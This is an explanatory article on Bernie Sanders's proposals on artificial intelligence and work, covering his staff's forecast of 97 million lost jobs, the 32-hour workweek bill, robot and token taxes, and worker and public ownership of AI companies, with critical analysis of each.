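# Bernie Sanders's proposals on artificial intelligence and work

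## Sanders's role in the Senate and his forecast of 100 million lost jobs

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, is a self-described democratic socialist who sits with the Democrats. From senior posts on a Senate committee, he has argued that artificial intelligence will enrich its few owners at the expense of workers unless Congress passes laws to direct the gains elsewhere. He has proposed a shorter workweek, a tax on automation, worker and public ownership of companies, and a halt to building AI data centers, and he has worked with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on the technology's dangers. His best-known figure is his staff's October 2025 forecast that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

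### The committee and the 2026 election

Sanders has argued much of this case from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which handles bills on wages and hours, unions, private pensions, schools and public health. The Finance Committee handles taxes, which limits what HELP can do with some of his ideas.

A committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings to hold and which bills get a committee vote, directs most of the staff, and leads any attempt to subpoena a witness. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority side, has staff and speaking time and can publish reports, but does not set the agenda. Sanders chaired the committee in 2023 and 2024. He has been its ranking member since January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana became chair.

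Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, and Sanders told Robinson (2026), in *Vermont's Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair*, that he intends to take the chair back. Campbell (2026), in *Sanders*, reported that Democrats will hold a 56–44 majority when the new Congress begins in January, and that Rand Paul of Kentucky plans to serve as the committee's top Republican. Lim (2026), in *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt*, reported in October that Cassidy's departure had left that post open. Sanders will not formally hold the chair until the new Senate organizes itself, but no rival has appeared in the news coverage.

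Sanders's first priority as chair will be health insurance. He also promised a "hard look at the impact of AI and robotics," according to News From The States' *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate* (2026). As chair, he will be able to call AI executives to testify and bring his labor bills to a committee vote. Passing them will be harder because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster on the Senate floor and President Trump can still veto them, according to CBS News's *Democrats' election rout is poised to dramatically reorder federal health policy* (2026).

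### Productivity and pay since 1973

Sanders (2025) put his argument to a conservative audience in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, a Fox News op-ed published on October 6, 2025. He asked why Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and robotics. He doubted that they want to raise anyone's standard of living, and answered that the investment "will increase their wealth and power exponentially." In his account, companies will use the machines to cut labor costs, the owners will keep the savings, and workers will lose their jobs and incomes. He objects to who decides how the technology is used and who gets the proceeds, not to the technology itself.

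The historical half of the argument comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which the Senate HELP Committee minority staff released the same day. Sanders's own staff wrote it, and the full committee did not adopt it. The staff write that since 1973, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. They reason that if five decades of new technology produced that result, AI will widen the gap further and faster.

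The $30 loss in weekly wages depends on the price index used to adjust for inflation, which the staff did not name. They used average weekly earnings for production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up roughly four-fifths of private-sector workers. The Consumer Price Index shows much more inflation since 1973 than the index of personal consumption prices that the Federal Reserve prefers, in part because the older CPI counted house prices and mortgage rates in a way that exaggerated inflation in the late 1970s. The loss is only about 3% of the current weekly wage, which is a little above $1,000, and switching to the Federal Reserve's preferred index turns it into a gain.

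These workers also work fewer paid hours, averaging about 34 a week now, down from about 37 in 1973. If weekly pay fell by 3% while hours fell by 8%, hourly pay rose by around 6%. Some of the drop in hours reflects part-time work that people did not choose, so not all of it is extra leisure. Weekly earnings also leave out employer-paid health insurance and retirement contributions, which have grown as a share of what employers spend on labor, though much of that growth has gone to costlier medical care. The profit figure is also flawed because it is a total for the whole economy, which has about twice as many jobs as in 1973. Profit per worker has risen by something like 130%, roughly in step with productivity.

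A rise in hourly pay of 6%, or even 20 or 30%, is far less than the 150% rise in productivity. Ordinary pay has trailed productivity by a wide margin, but the claim that it has fallen depends on the choice of index and on using weekly rather than hourly pay. The staff also cite a RAND Corporation estimate that the bottom 90% of Americans would have received $79 trillion more since 1975 if the distribution of income had not changed. They call this sum redistributed wealth, although RAND measured income.

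The HELP Committee minority staff rely on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for the link to machines. They traced 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to automation. The workers whose relative pay fell were those who specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. This is good evidence that automation can hurt particular groups of workers, but it concerns differences in pay among workers, while Sanders's claim is about the split between workers and owners.

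### How the staff reached 97 million

The forecast is based on O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. The HELP Committee minority staff found detailed task lists for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all, of which O*NET labels 11,905 "core" and 3,733 "supplemental." They then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to rate every task on a four-level scale: within ten years, AI or automated machinery could do none of it, do it with a human in the loop, do part of it, or do all of it.

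Next the staff combined the ratings into one automation score per occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. The natural reading is a weighted average:

score = (2 × sum of core ratings + sum of supplemental ratings) ÷ (2 × number of core tasks + number of supplemental tasks)

They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results. The total was 97 million, or roughly three in five American jobs.

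In any row of the staff's results, dividing the number of jobs lost by the percentage lost gives the total number of people employed. For fast food and counter workers, the staff forecast a loss of 89%, or 3,310,372 jobs, which implies a workforce of about 3.7 million.

| Occupation | Share of jobs lost | Jobs lost | Implied 2023 workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 | 3.7 million |
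| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 | 3.0 million |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 | 2.2 million |
| Home health aides | 40% | 1,574,601 | 3.9 million |
| Personal care aides | 25% | 973,098 | 3.9 million |

The last two rows appear to count the same people twice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one employment figure, about 3.9 million, for home health and personal care aides combined, and the staff seem to have applied it to each occupation separately. The error would add between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs to the total, which is small against 97 million, but it suggests that nobody checked the matching closely. Figures stated down to the single job are also far more precise than a four-level rating can support.

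A bigger problem is that the staff mention converting scores into shares of jobs but never explain how. Suppose a hypothetical occupation has ten core tasks, which count double, and five supplemental ones, and machines can fully do six of the core tasks and nothing else. Its score is 12 out of 25, or 48%. An employer with a hundred such workers might dismiss 48 of them, or might keep them all and have them do more of the remaining work, or might cut prices, win customers and hire more people. The score is the same in each case, so it doesn't determine how many jobs are lost. The staff also don't say how much a "partially" automated task counts, or whether it counts for more than a task that needs a human in the loop.

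The staff based their rating scheme on earlier work by OpenAI researchers, who estimated how many jobs have tasks that language models could affect. This measures exposure, and an exposed worker may gain a helpful tool or lose the job. The staff treat exposure as job loss elsewhere as well. They cite Goldman Sachs as predicting the loss of 300 million jobs worldwide, but the bank's 2023 analysis referred to exposing the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation. Their summary also quotes the insurer UnitedHealth as expecting that AI "will direct over half of our calls." The full sentence, which they print later, ends with "to the best resource," so it refers to routing calls rather than answering them.

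The calculation leaves out costs, so a machine that could do a task counts the same whether it is cheaper than a worker or ten times more expensive. It also doesn't model how fast businesses adopt new tools. And it subtracts jobs without adding any, so it measures gross job displacement and doesn't predict employment or unemployment in 2035.

### Caveats, critics and a defense

The HELP Committee minority staff acknowledge some of this uncertainty. They write, "The reality is no one knows exactly what will happen," and describe the figure as "one potential future" in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The announcement from Sanders's office and the news coverage were less cautious. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* said AI could replace "up to 97 million jobs," which suggests an upper limit that the method doesn't provide, since GPT-4.1 may have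 rated tasks too low as easily as too high. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* said that 15 of the 20 listed occupations "will see" more than half their workers replaced.

According to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, Republicans responded that the United States should lead in AI and that heavy regulation could help China. That argument doesn't address how the job-loss figure was calculated. Research on such forecasts in general offers more useful criticism. For *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity read 28 widely cited publications and found 13 that reported or predicted significant displacement. More than half of those 13 used an AI model. The group warned that the direst predictions get the most attention despite serious limitations. A language model's forecast of what language models will do in ten years is a guess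 based on its training text, and the staff describe no test of it against past automation or human experts.

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor-market analyst Berger (2026) objects to forecasts based only on supply. Berger argues that if AI lets the economy produce vastly more, someone has to buy the extra output, and what people choose to buy will create work. Berger expects a great deal of disruption, often very unpleasant for the people affected, but is reasonably confident that it will not cause lasting mass unemployment.

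The staff argue that artificial labor, their term for AI and automation used in place of workers, could take newly created jobs too, so learning to code would not help a laid-off factory worker if a machine also writes the code. They cite research by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that from 1987 to 2016 automation removed jobs faster than new kinds of work appeared. The estimate of 97 million lost jobs is best defended as a stress test, like those regulators run on banks. It shows what would happen if machines became able to do most tasks and employers used them wherever they could. That is a reasonable exercise, because a legislature that waits for layoffs before preparing will be late. However, it does not show that the outcome is likely. It shows that the staff's remedies, which range from a 32-hour week to a robot tax, might be needed, but not how large the need would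 be.

### The labor market since the forecast

A year later, no job losses on that scale have begun. Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, though employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest since the series began. In October 2025, the month the staff published the forecast, researchers from Yale and Brookings found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable. A Yale analysis in October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

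*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them.

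Similarly, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find new jobs. The rate at which people leave their jobs has not risen faster in these occupations than in others. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall.

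How much of this is due to AI remains in dispute. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Both results can be true, since a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. The gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* also shrinks after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. That paper presents its findings as descriptive and does not claim to have shown cause.

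Customer service is an obvious place to test the forecast because chatbots already do some of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The staff forecast that 83% of US customer service jobs will disappear in ten years, or about 16% of the remaining jobs each year. The two figures are not directly comparable because Revelio measures the net change in one industry worldwide over less than three years, while the staff estimate gross losses in one American occupation over ten. Revelio's figure includes countries that gain work when American companies move it abroad, and many American customer service workers are employed in shops, banks and insurance offices. Adoption may also start slowly and then speed up. The decline is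 in the direction the staff predicted, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, lists customer service among the occupations where young workers have lost ground while older ones have held steady.

Sanders's argument about who gains from AI could hold even if few jobs vanish. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment where AI use is high. But they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, with the largest effect among low-paid workers and no significant effect on top earners. They conclude that firms are capturing the gains by holding down pay, which resembles what Sanders says happened after 1973. This is a single study, however, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with employers adjusting hiring but not base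 pay.

AI has improved much faster than the job figures have changed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Such a large improvement with so few layoffs shows how inaccurate it is to assume, as the staff's method does, that employers will use machines for all the work machines can do. The speed of the improvement also makes the low number of layoffs in 2026 a poor guide to 2035. However, the index covers only work done at a computer, and most of the staff's twenty largest projected losses are in hands-on jobs such as stocking shelves, serving food and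 nursing.

Professional forecasters expect AI to displace many workers, but far fewer than the staff's figure. The Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, about 15 million people, over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs also found that companies have historically made their automation layoffs during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good years, dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. The United States has not had a recession since capable AI agents arrived, so the forecasts, including Goldman's, have not been tested under the conditions in which Briggs expects most of the losses.

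## The 32-hour workweek bill and the 2024 hearing

On March 14, 2024, Sanders and Senator Laphonza Butler of California introduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act (S. 3947). Sanders, who then chaired the HELP Committee, held a hearing on the bill the same day. The 2025 report later included a 32-hour workweek among its remedies.

The bill would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law that entitles covered employees to one and a half times their regular pay after 40 hours in a week. Longer weeks would remain legal but cost employers more. The U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024) would lower the overtime threshold to 38 hours for a year beginning at least 180 days after enactment, and then, in yearly steps, to 36, 34 and 32. The 32-hour standard would arrive about three and a half years after enactment at the earliest. The bill would also require daily overtime, which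 federal law does not now require, at time and a half after eight hours and double pay after twelve, with no phase-in. Employers could not cut an affected worker's total weekly compensation, regular rate or benefits because of the change.

The bill would benefit only "nonexempt" employees, those with a legal right to overtime, most of whom are hourly workers. It leaves out exempt managers and professionals, as well as independent contractors such as Uber drivers. According to *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), from the office of Mark Takano, a House Democrat from California, 8% of full-time salaried workers now qualify for overtime on the basis of salary alone, down from nearly 63% in 1975. Sanders and Takano have a separate bill to raise that share.

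The 2024 bill never left committee. Sanders and Takano reintroduced it on September 8, 2026, and the House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10323* (2026). The new version has the same phase-in and daily overtime rules, according to Sataua's *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (2026). It will expire with the current Congress in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

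### What happens to a $20-an-hour worker

Roger King, a lawyer for the HR Policy Association, which represents personnel chiefs at large companies, gave an example in his testimony. A worker on $20 an hour earns $800 for 40 hours. If the week falls to 32 hours and weekly pay stays at $800, the hourly rate rises to $25. The employer's labor cost per unit of output stays the same only if the worker produces 25% more each hour, because 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25.

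Output per hour takes about eleven years to rise by 25% if it grows 2% a year, and about seven years at 3.2%, the rate in late 2023. The bill allows about half the shorter period, so either AI would have to speed up productivity growth a great deal or someone other than the worker would have to pay for part of the time off.

The pay of a worker who stays at 40 hours is less clear, because the bill does not specify which hourly rate is used to calculate overtime.

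| Schedule | Hourly base | Weekly pay | Extra cost over a 32-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours under the bill | $25 | $800 | none |
| 40 hours, if the base rises | $25 | $1,100 | $300 |
| 40 hours, if the base stays put | $20 | $880 | $80 |

In his written answers, King assumed that the base would rise. The last eight hours would then cost the employer $37.50 each, which would give it a strong reason to send people home or hire someone else. But the Senate text only forbids reducing the regular rate, and a worker who stays at 40 hours on a $20 base loses nothing. On that reading, the last eight hours cost $10 each, half the normal wage, and the employer would do best to keep the 40-hour week. The bill could therefore shorten the working week or merely give people a 10% raise, depending on how a court or the Labor Department read it.

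The pay guarantee leaves other questions unresolved. It protects employees "brought within the purview" of the overtime rule by the new law, wording carried over from 1966 amendments. The phrase suits workers gaining overtime rights for the first time, but most of the people Sanders wants to help already have them. King also pointed out that the guarantee might not cover new hires. If it doesn't, an employer could hire a replacement at $20 an hour for 32 hours, or $640 a week, and the guarantee would cover fewer workers as staff turned over.

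### The case Sanders and his witnesses made

Sanders said the hearing was, as far as he knew, the Senate's first on the subject since 1955, when the union leader Walter Reuther testified that automation could make a four-day week possible. In the Senate HELP Committee's transcript, *Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024), Sanders argued that the 40-hour standard dates from 1940, that technology has transformed output since then, and that workers have seen little of the gain. He said that AI and robotics will transform output again, and that this time part of the benefit should be a shorter week.

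He also said that American workers are over 400% more productive than in the 1940s. Sanders's office repeated the figure in 2026 in *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, again without a source. Juliet Schor, a Boston College economist and sociologist who testified for the bill, also used 400%, but her footnote gives inflation-adjusted output per hour as $22 in 1950 and $83 in 2022, a rise of 277%. Output per hour would also have had to grow by a third in the 1940s for the increase since 1940 to reach 400%, which is possible, but nobody at the hearing showed that it did.

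Even a 277% gain is far more than the 25% that a 32-hour week requires. But employers can't draw on past gains, because those have already gone into wages, profits and lower prices. Paying for shorter hours out of them means taking money from whoever has it now. Sanders would accept that, since he thinks too much of it went to owners. Schor (2025), in *Statement by Juliet Schor*, calculated that Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands used between 25% and 38% of their productivity growth between 1973 and 2019 to cut hours, while the United States used less than 8%.

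Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, described factory workers who work twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and later need joint replacements. His union had asked for a 32-hour week in its 2023 strike against the three big Detroit carmakers and did not get it. Cassidy later asked him in writing whether members on such schedules would keep working them for the extra overtime pay. Fain replied that workers want time, not more overtime. He may be right, but the bill would make long weeks more attractive to workers who need money, as well as costlier for employers.

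Jon Leland, chief strategy officer of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, reported that its 118 employees cut their week by nine hours on average in a 2022 pilot. The company hit 95% of its goals, up from 62%, and staff retention rose from 82% to 98%. Kickstarter cut meetings and low-value work and reduced vacation from 20 days to 16.

Schor made the argument most specific to AI when she returned to the committee in October 2025. If AI lets a company's staff do the same work in 20% fewer hours and customers don't buy more, the company can dismiss one worker in five or give everyone an extra day off. Schor warned that keeping the five-day week would "turbocharge layoffs." She noted that annual working hours in rich countries fell from about 3,000 to 2,000 between 1870 and 1970, which greatly reduced the number of jobs that industrial economies had to replace. The economist Alex Tabarrok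 makes a similar point in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), arguing that less work can mean unemployment, but can also mean a shorter week or a longer retirement.

### Objections and replies

Cassidy, then the ranking member, used the same arithmetic as King. He said that a 25% rise in hourly labor costs would "destroy some employers" and that a family restaurant gets little help from AI. Schor replied that 78% of the American and Canadian organizations in her trials had 50 or fewer employees, but restaurants made up only 1% of the companies in her studies. The number of small firms in the trials doesn't answer Cassidy's objection, because a ten-person restaurant still has to serve dinner and can't save time as a design agency of that size can, by dropping a meeting.

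A shorter week is harder still to apply to work that needs someone present. King described a refinery that runs around the clock with four crews and would need a fifth. He also cited hospital nurses who work three twelve-hour shifts a week. Twelve of their 36 hours would become daily overtime, so the hospital would owe them 42 hours' pay, about 17% more, even if no hour earned more than one overtime premium. Schor's health care example was Temple University Hospital, where turnover among inpatient nurse leaders fell to zero after they moved to a four-day week. Under questioning, she confirmed that these were managers, not the nurses on the wards.

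Leland gave a better counterexample, the police department in Golden, Colorado, which moved to a 32-hour week in July 2023. Within six months, it had faster response times and had saved $115,000 in overtime. This is only one department, but it shows that some round-the-clock services can cut hours without slowing down. National Nurses United, a union whose members work the shifts King described, endorsed the 2026 bill.

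In a letter in the Senate HELP Committee record, nine trade groups, including the restaurant, retail and hotel associations, warned of higher prices and worse labor shortages. Fain blamed recent inflation on corporate greed and said that workers were refusing bad jobs rather than disappearing. His replies don't cover how a 25% increase in hourly pay would affect prices. If wages take 30% of a restaurant's revenue and output per hour doesn't rise, the restaurant would need to raise prices by about 7.5% to cover the cost. Customers would lose from that, but it would be a one-time increase spread over the phase-in, which is milder than the "napalm upon the fire of inflation" that Cassidy predicted.

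Cassidy also expected employers to send jobs abroad or replace people with machines. Schor answered that the trials displaced no labor because people did five days' work in four. Her answer is hard to reconcile with Takano's argument, in a written statement supporting the bill, that shorter weeks would spread work among more people. An employer has no reason to hire if its staff produce as much in four days as in five. If they produce less and it hires more people, its costs rise and the machines Sanders worries about become cheaper by comparison. Schor's 2025 argument avoids this problem only where AI has already raised output per hour.

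King and Cassidy both stressed that any company can already adopt a 32-hour week, so the decision can be left to the market. Sanders replied that it had been left to the market for 50 years and the gains had gone to the top 1%. Schor added in 2025 that the country has been stuck at a five-day week for 85 years, and that the five-day week needed government help to spread.

### What the four-day-week trials measured

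Schor leads the research on trials organized with the nonprofit 4 Day Week Global. Employers keep pay at 100%, cut hours to about 80% and aim for 100% of previous output. They prepare for two months, then run the new schedule for six. Schor's team surveys employees before and after. Goldberg (2025) reports in *Book Review* that by 2025 the research covered 245 organizations and 8,700 employees in eight countries.

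In the American and Canadian group that Schor described at the hearing, 69% of employees had lower burnout scores and over 40% reported better physical and mental health. The gains lasted a year, and the employees whose hours fell the most improved the most. The early trials had no comparison group, but in 2025 Schor and colleagues published a peer-reviewed study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that had one. In that study, burnout, job satisfaction and health improved among 2,896 employees at 141 organizations, but not among workers at 12 companies that kept their usual hours.

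The evidence on output is much weaker. Schor told the committee that her team had no common measure of productivity; companies rated the effect at 7.7 out of 10. A fact sheet from Bernie Sanders's office, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, credits a British pilot with a 35% average rise in revenue but does not give the baseline. Fortune (2026) reported that in another pilot, revenue rose 8% during the trial and was 38% higher than in the same period a year earlier. The 35% looks like a year-on-year figure, which includes a year of ordinary growth and, for trials in 2022, recovery from the pandemic.

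Liberty Vittert, a data scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, told the committee that the companies had selected themselves. Firms try a four-day week when they expect it to work, but a law would also bind firms that had considered and rejected it. Schor replied that the findings hold across industries and countries, but most of the companies she studied do white-collar work, and she knew of no assembly lines in the British pilot. Many employees at these companies are probably exempt from overtime, so the bill wouldn't cover them. Kickstarter has no hourly workers and pays no overtime.

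The best evidence that the schedule's benefits make up for the lost hours is that companies keep it. Of the 202 organizations in Schor's sample, 91% still had it after at least a year. Vittert suspected that employers find it hard to take back a day off once they have given it. That probably explains some of the figure, but a business losing a fifth of its output would take the day back anyway.

### What happened in countries that required shorter hours

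A compulsory cut would be a better test than a voluntary trial. Cassidy and Vittert both said that Japan shortened its week from 46 to 30 hours between 1988 and 1996 and that output fell by 20%. They gave no source, and the claim is wrong. Japan lowered its statutory week to 40 hours, not 30, and its economy was larger in 1996 than in 1988. Sanders also used a flawed example, Belgium's four-day week. As Cassidy pointed out, Belgians who use it work their full hours over four longer days.

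The closest precedent is France, which cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting with large firms in 2000, and gave employers payroll-tax relief that Sanders's bill does not offer. Output per hour had to rise 11% to make up for the lost time, compared with 25% for a move from 40 hours to 32. Vittert said that French workers were no happier after seven years. In *Are the French Happy with the 35-Hour Workweek?* (2006), the economists Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared large firms with small ones, which switched later. They found no significant effect on total employment, but more people took second jobs and some moved to small firms where they could work longer. Schor saw no increase in second jobs in her trials, which suggests that a mandate applies to some people who would rather work longer.

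### Whether AI delivers the extra 25%

At the hearing, Vittert said nobody yet knew whether AI would produce a surge in productivity. There is now some evidence from software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build still take time, which limits the gain from faster coding. A 30% rise in releases would still exceed the 25% threshold if each release were worth as much as before. But downloads did not rise to match, and unused software does not help an employer fund a shorter workweek.

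OpenAI has also proposed pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI proposes four-day workweek to share AI productivity gains* (2026). The pilots would hold output steady, so a company would find out whether AI had freed up enough time before committing to the schedule, whereas Sanders's bill sets the dates for the shorter week in advance.

The 2024 fact sheet from Bernie Sanders's office cites an estimate that AI could allow 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, to work four days a week within a decade. The estimate predates today's AI agents and may be too low. But the bill would bring a faster and broader change, reaching every nonexempt worker in about three and a half years. Employers whose output AI had not raised enough by then would have to pay for the shorter week through lower profits, higher prices or smaller future raises.

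## Taxing automation and sharing ownership of AI

A 32-hour week helps only people who still have a job. For everyone else, Sanders wants to tax automation, or to give workers and the public part ownership of the companies that profit from it. In two short passages of their 2025 report, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff called for a robot tax, a "direct excise tax" on AI and automation that large corporations would pay, with the revenue going to workers harmed by the technology. They did not specify a rate or a tax base, so the tax could apply to each machine, to a company's software spending or to each worker it dismisses.

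### The robot tax and the write-off for equipment

The staff's other, more definite tax idea is to end fast write-offs, which let a business deduct most or all of a machine's cost from its taxable income at once instead of over several years. A company that pays the 21% corporate rate and deducts the full cost of a $100,000 machine saves $21,000 in the first year, instead of spreading that saving over five or seven years. Ending fast write-offs would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years, according to the Tax Policy Center's 2020 analysis of Sanders's tax plans. That estimate predates the 2025 tax law, which expanded the write-offs by about $360 billion over ten years. The write-offs also cover tractors and delivery vans, so ending them would raise taxes on far more than AI.

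The case for both taxes rests on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), in which economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labor at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker will do a job for $40,000 a year after tax, and a machine that can do the same job costs $48,000 a year before tax. Without taxes, the worker is cheaper. At those tax rates, the worker costs the employer about $53,300 and the machine about $50,500, so the employer automates.

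Defenders of fast write-offs reply that companies also deduct wages immediately, so the write-off only treats machines the same way. They attribute the gap between taxes on labor and capital mostly to payroll and income taxes, and say Congress could narrow it by cutting those. Acemoglu and his coauthors also favor lower taxes on labor, along with higher taxes on capital.

Economists who have modeled a robot tax mostly find a case for a small one. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best rate at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots only until today's routine workers retire. The tax makes production less efficient, which is worth accepting to protect people too far into their careers to switch, but not to protect younger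 people, who can train for other work. That conclusion assumes other work exists, so the argument for ending the tax is much weaker if artificial labor takes the new jobs as well, as the staff fear.

A robot tax would be hard to draft. In the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute pointed to the problem of defining a robot. A self-checkout machine replaces a cashier, but a software update that lets three accountants do the work of four also replaces a worker, in a sense. Taxing dismissals instead would miss a new company that used automation instead of hiring anyone. South Korea's 2017 measure, which the press called the first robot tax, avoided the need for a definition by reducing an existing tax deduction for automation equipment.

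Sanders told the Washington Examiner in October 2025 that he would introduce a robot-tax bill, "Not tomorrow, but we will." The news coverage since then does not mention such a bill. The closest equivalent came from three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, in August 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3% of their revenue from AI services. A company with $10 billion in taxable revenue would owe at least $300 million. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

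*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, presents the tax as a way to help offset the tax break for automating a job. Taxing the sellers of AI also means the government would not have to define a robot or prove why someone was laid off. But the rate would rise in any recession, even one AI did not cause, and a company running a free model on its own computers would probably avoid the tax.

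### Stock, board seats and buyout loans

The staff would also make large companies transfer at least 20% of their stock to employees over ten years, through Democratic Employee Ownership Funds. Sanders ran on a similar plan in his 2020 presidential campaign. A company with 100 shares that met the 20% minimum by issuing new ones would have to issue 25, since 25 is 20% of 125.

Some workers would gain far more than others. A fifth of a $1 trillion chip company with 40,000 employees comes to $5 million each, while a fifth of a $100 billion restaurant chain with 400,000 employees comes to $50,000 each. People without a job would get nothing. The staff partly address this by requiring "substantial severance in the form of equity" for anyone laid off because of AI. But an employer could avoid paying it by giving another reason for the layoff, and workers who did receive it would hold stock in the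 company that had laid them off.

Workers would elect at least 45% of the directors, an idea the staff compare to German practice. Germany gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of its largest companies, though the chair, whom shareholders effectively choose, can break ties. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended a requirement to give workers a third of the seats. Worker directors made no difference to wages, and companies with them invested more in capital such as machinery. The investment finding is evidence against critics who expect worker directors to deter investment, while the wage finding is evidence against Sanders's expectation that they will win workers a larger share.

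The last part of the plan would provide at least $10 billion for loans to help employees buy the businesses they work for. At $5 million a business, that would finance 2,000 buyouts before any repayments came in. The loans might suit a machine shop whose owner is retiring, but they would give workers no stake in the companies that make AI.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

By 2026, Sanders had moved from proposing an ownership stake for employees to proposing one for every American. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which he introduced in the Senate on June 18, 2026, would put half the stock of large AI companies into a publicly owned investment fund. The bill had no cosponsors that day and went to the Finance Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026), so Sanders will not control its progress even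 if he chairs the HELP Committee. Like his workweek bill, it will expire in January unless he reintroduces it.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, chips and other computing infrastructure, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Robot makers would pay it, not employers that replace workers with robots.

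Companies would pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. To give the government half, the company must issue 100 new shares, because 50 would make up only a third of the new total. A founder with 20 shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 20% to 10%. The government would receive each class of stock in proportion, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

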